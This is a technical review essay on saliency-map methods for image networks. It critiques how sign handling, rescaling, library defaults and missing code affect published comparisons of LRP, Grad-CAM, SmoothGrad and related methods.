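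### Signs and scales across the two kinds of image

The ranking from the brain results reversed on 7,769 ImageNet photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers used the same implementations for both but processed the maps differently. For photographs, they summed the scores over the colour channels and discarded negative sums.

Suppose a pixel on the object has derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 in its three channels, and a background pixel has 0.1 in each. The sums are −0.4 and 0.3. Taking the absolute values of the sums gives the object 57% of the total, while discarding negative sums gives it nothing. The choice affects SmoothGrad more than LRP rules that mostly produce positive scores. A negative gradient only means that brightening the pixel would lower the logit, which can be true of a dark nose that helped the network recognise a dog.

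The researchers had a reason for the change, since the map for a labeled photograph is meant to show what supports one class. But the reversal reflects both the type of image and the processing. Applying both kinds of processing to both sets of images would separate the two effects.

The main figures also rescale the scores within each row, so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. Scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 would appear as 0, 0.5 and 1. To see how large the differences are, readers need the unscaled scores in the supplementary tables.

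Scaling individual maps can change a conclusion about patients. In a separate analysis, the researchers explained age predictions for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for matched controls. LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation assigned the ventricles more importance in patients than in controls, while SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input assigned them less. The researchers argue that these results can't both be true.

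Each saliency map had been divided by its own 99th percentile. If the ventricles score 2 in both a patient and a control, but the 99th percentile is 8 in the patient and 4 in the control, the scaled scores are 0.25 and 0.5. The ventricles then seem to matter less in the patient, although their original score is the same. Two methods can likewise give the ventricles different scaled scores because they highlight other parts of the brain differently.

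### The ground truth in the brain benchmark

A correct map can also score lower if the network legitimately uses other regions. Suppose a region's measured size is $a = c + g$, where $c$ is a local part, $g$ reflects the whole brain, and the two are independent. A network trained to predict $c$ can compute $a - g$, using other regions to measure $g$. Its gradient is 1 with respect to $a$ and −1 with respect to $g$, so half of the absolute gradient map lies outside the region. Blanking out the region still makes prediction impossible, because $g$ alone contains no information about $c$, so the researchers' check would succeed here too.

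The supplement to *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* acknowledges this possibility, but the main text treats any score outside the region as a failure of the saliency method. SmoothGrad's few false positives suggest that strong gradients outside the region were rare. But LRP weights the same evidence differently, so some of its "artifacts" may still reflect the network.

The benchmark is strong evidence against using these LRP presets and Grad-CAM unchanged on such scans. It is weaker evidence about the methods in general, because unsuitable rules, a coarse grid and the treatment of signs could account for much of the result. It is also unclear whether the code follows the definitions. The researchers list the versions of their explanation libraries (Zennit 0.5.1, Captum 0.7.0 and pytorch-grad-cam 1.5.4), which helps with checking, but the paper has a placeholder instead of a link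 to their own code.

### Benchmarks that combine several libraries

Few libraries offer every method, so researchers often combine libraries. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) used Google's PAIR saliency library for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and pytorch-grad-cam for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and measured how similar the two networks' maps were, with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image.

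Without this averaging, the SSIM was 0.163 for the plain gradient and 0.872 for Grad-CAM. Ye and Farnia describe drawing Grad-CAM maps as coloured overlays on the photograph, and they mention a separate SSIM setting for colour images. If they computed SSIM on the overlays, both images contained the same photograph, which would tend to raise the score. The gap may therefore not show that Grad-CAM depends far less on the training data.

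A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let each overlay be an equal mix of the photograph and a heat map, all with variance $v$ and the same mean, and let the two heat maps be unrelated to each other and to the photograph. Each overlay has variance $v/2$, and their covariance is $v/4$. Ignoring SSIM's small constants,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\cdot v/4}{v/2+v/2} = 0.5,$$

although the heat maps have nothing in common. Real Grad-CAM maps vary slowly, so within SSIM's small windows most of the variation would come from the photograph, and the similarity could be higher still.

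Ye and Farnia's other measure is the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map. It gives a much smaller gap, 0.061 for the plain gradient and 0.110 for Grad-CAM. This measure also doesn't test quite the same thing for both methods. One cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024 pixels of the photograph, so for Grad-CAM the top 500 pixels mostly show whether the two maps peak in the same place.

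These problems matter less for Ye and Farnia's own question of how averaging changes each method's maps. They used the same library for the averaged and original versions of a method, so many errors would affect both. The risk is greater for readers who compare different methods in the same table.

Ye and Farnia specify the Grad-CAM layer, the 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, the 100 noisy copies and the random seed for choosing test images. They don't give library versions or a baseline for Integrated Gradients in their description of the implementation. On the conference's checklist, they answered "No" to providing source code with all dependencies specified, but "Yes" to providing the code, data and instructions for the main results. A reader with the code could look up the baseline, but might still have to guess which library versions produced the published numbers.

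### Default settings and a planted watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran several attribution methods with default parameter values to test whether the maps show what a network has learned. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs and added a translucent watermark to some pictures. In the first training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped the network tell them apart. In the second set it appeared on half of each, and in the third set it didn't appear at all.

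The networks that could use the watermark did so. Their AUROC, a measure of classification accuracy for which 0.5 means guessing, fell from 0.92 on similar test pictures to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet all five methods (DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two LRP rules) highlighted the watermark in every network. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance, while the training set explained at most 3%.

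Clark and colleagues took absolute values before comparing the maps because they wanted a general measure of importance that didn't favour one class. This may have removed a difference between the networks. Suppose the watermark's two pixels score 2 and 2 for "dog" in a network that relies on the watermark, and 2 and −2 in a network that only subtracts it from the picture. The average absolute score is 2 in both networks, but the signed scores add up to 4 in the first and 0 in the second. The finding therefore applies to unsigned heat maps, which are common, but may not apply to signed ones.

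The five methods are also less independent than their agreement suggests. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and the LRP ε-rule both multiply by the pixel's value. In a linear network, a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.1 gets a score of 0.09. If the programmer reverses the brightness encoding, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and a score of magnitude 0.01. Clark and colleagues did find much less importance on the watermark when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels. DeconvNet doesn't multiply by the input, so its results need a different explanation. Theory already predicts that its maps depend little on trained weights.

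A reader can judge such effects only if a paper names the library and version whose defaults it used.

### What users report, and what nobody has counted

Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, studied problems that people describe on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They searched nine tags, including "Saliency Map" and "GradCAM", and found 695 questions. Removing 21 duplicates and 11 questions that described no problem left 663, mostly about LIME and SHAP, a library that computes approximate Shapley values. Two people sorted the questions into seven types of problem.

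The most frequent types of problem were fitting an explanation tool to a particular model and disagreement between explanations. Roy and colleagues also estimated severity from the answers, treating a problem as more severe if fewer of its questions had an accepted answer or if that answer took longer to arrive. By this measure, fitting a tool to a model was the most severe problem, but disagreement between explanations came first in their survey of 52 practitioners. Most respondents wanted more consistent explanations and simpler integration.

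This difference makes sense if users find disagreements between maps hard to diagnose. An unsupported model often produces an error message that the user can paste into a question. Two maps may disagree because the methods differ, even if both are implemented correctly, because the settings differ, or because of a bug, and users can't tell which from the maps alone.

The study probably misses most silent errors, because people ask for help only after noticing a problem. Someone whose Guided Backpropagation program returns a plain gradient that looks plausible has no reason to post a question. The study's focus on LIME and SHAP also limits how far the results apply to gradient-based methods.

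None of the studies described here measures how often published saliency maps or method comparisons contain implementation errors. Roy and colleagues counted questions, Koenen and Wright compared libraries on small untrained networks, and Wall and colleagues counted papers that fail to explain how they adapted Grad-CAM. The known bugs show that such errors can reach published comparisons, but not how often they do. Estimating that rate would require testing the code from a random sample of published comparisons on networks with known maps. The estimate would exclude papers without public code, whose error rate could well be different.
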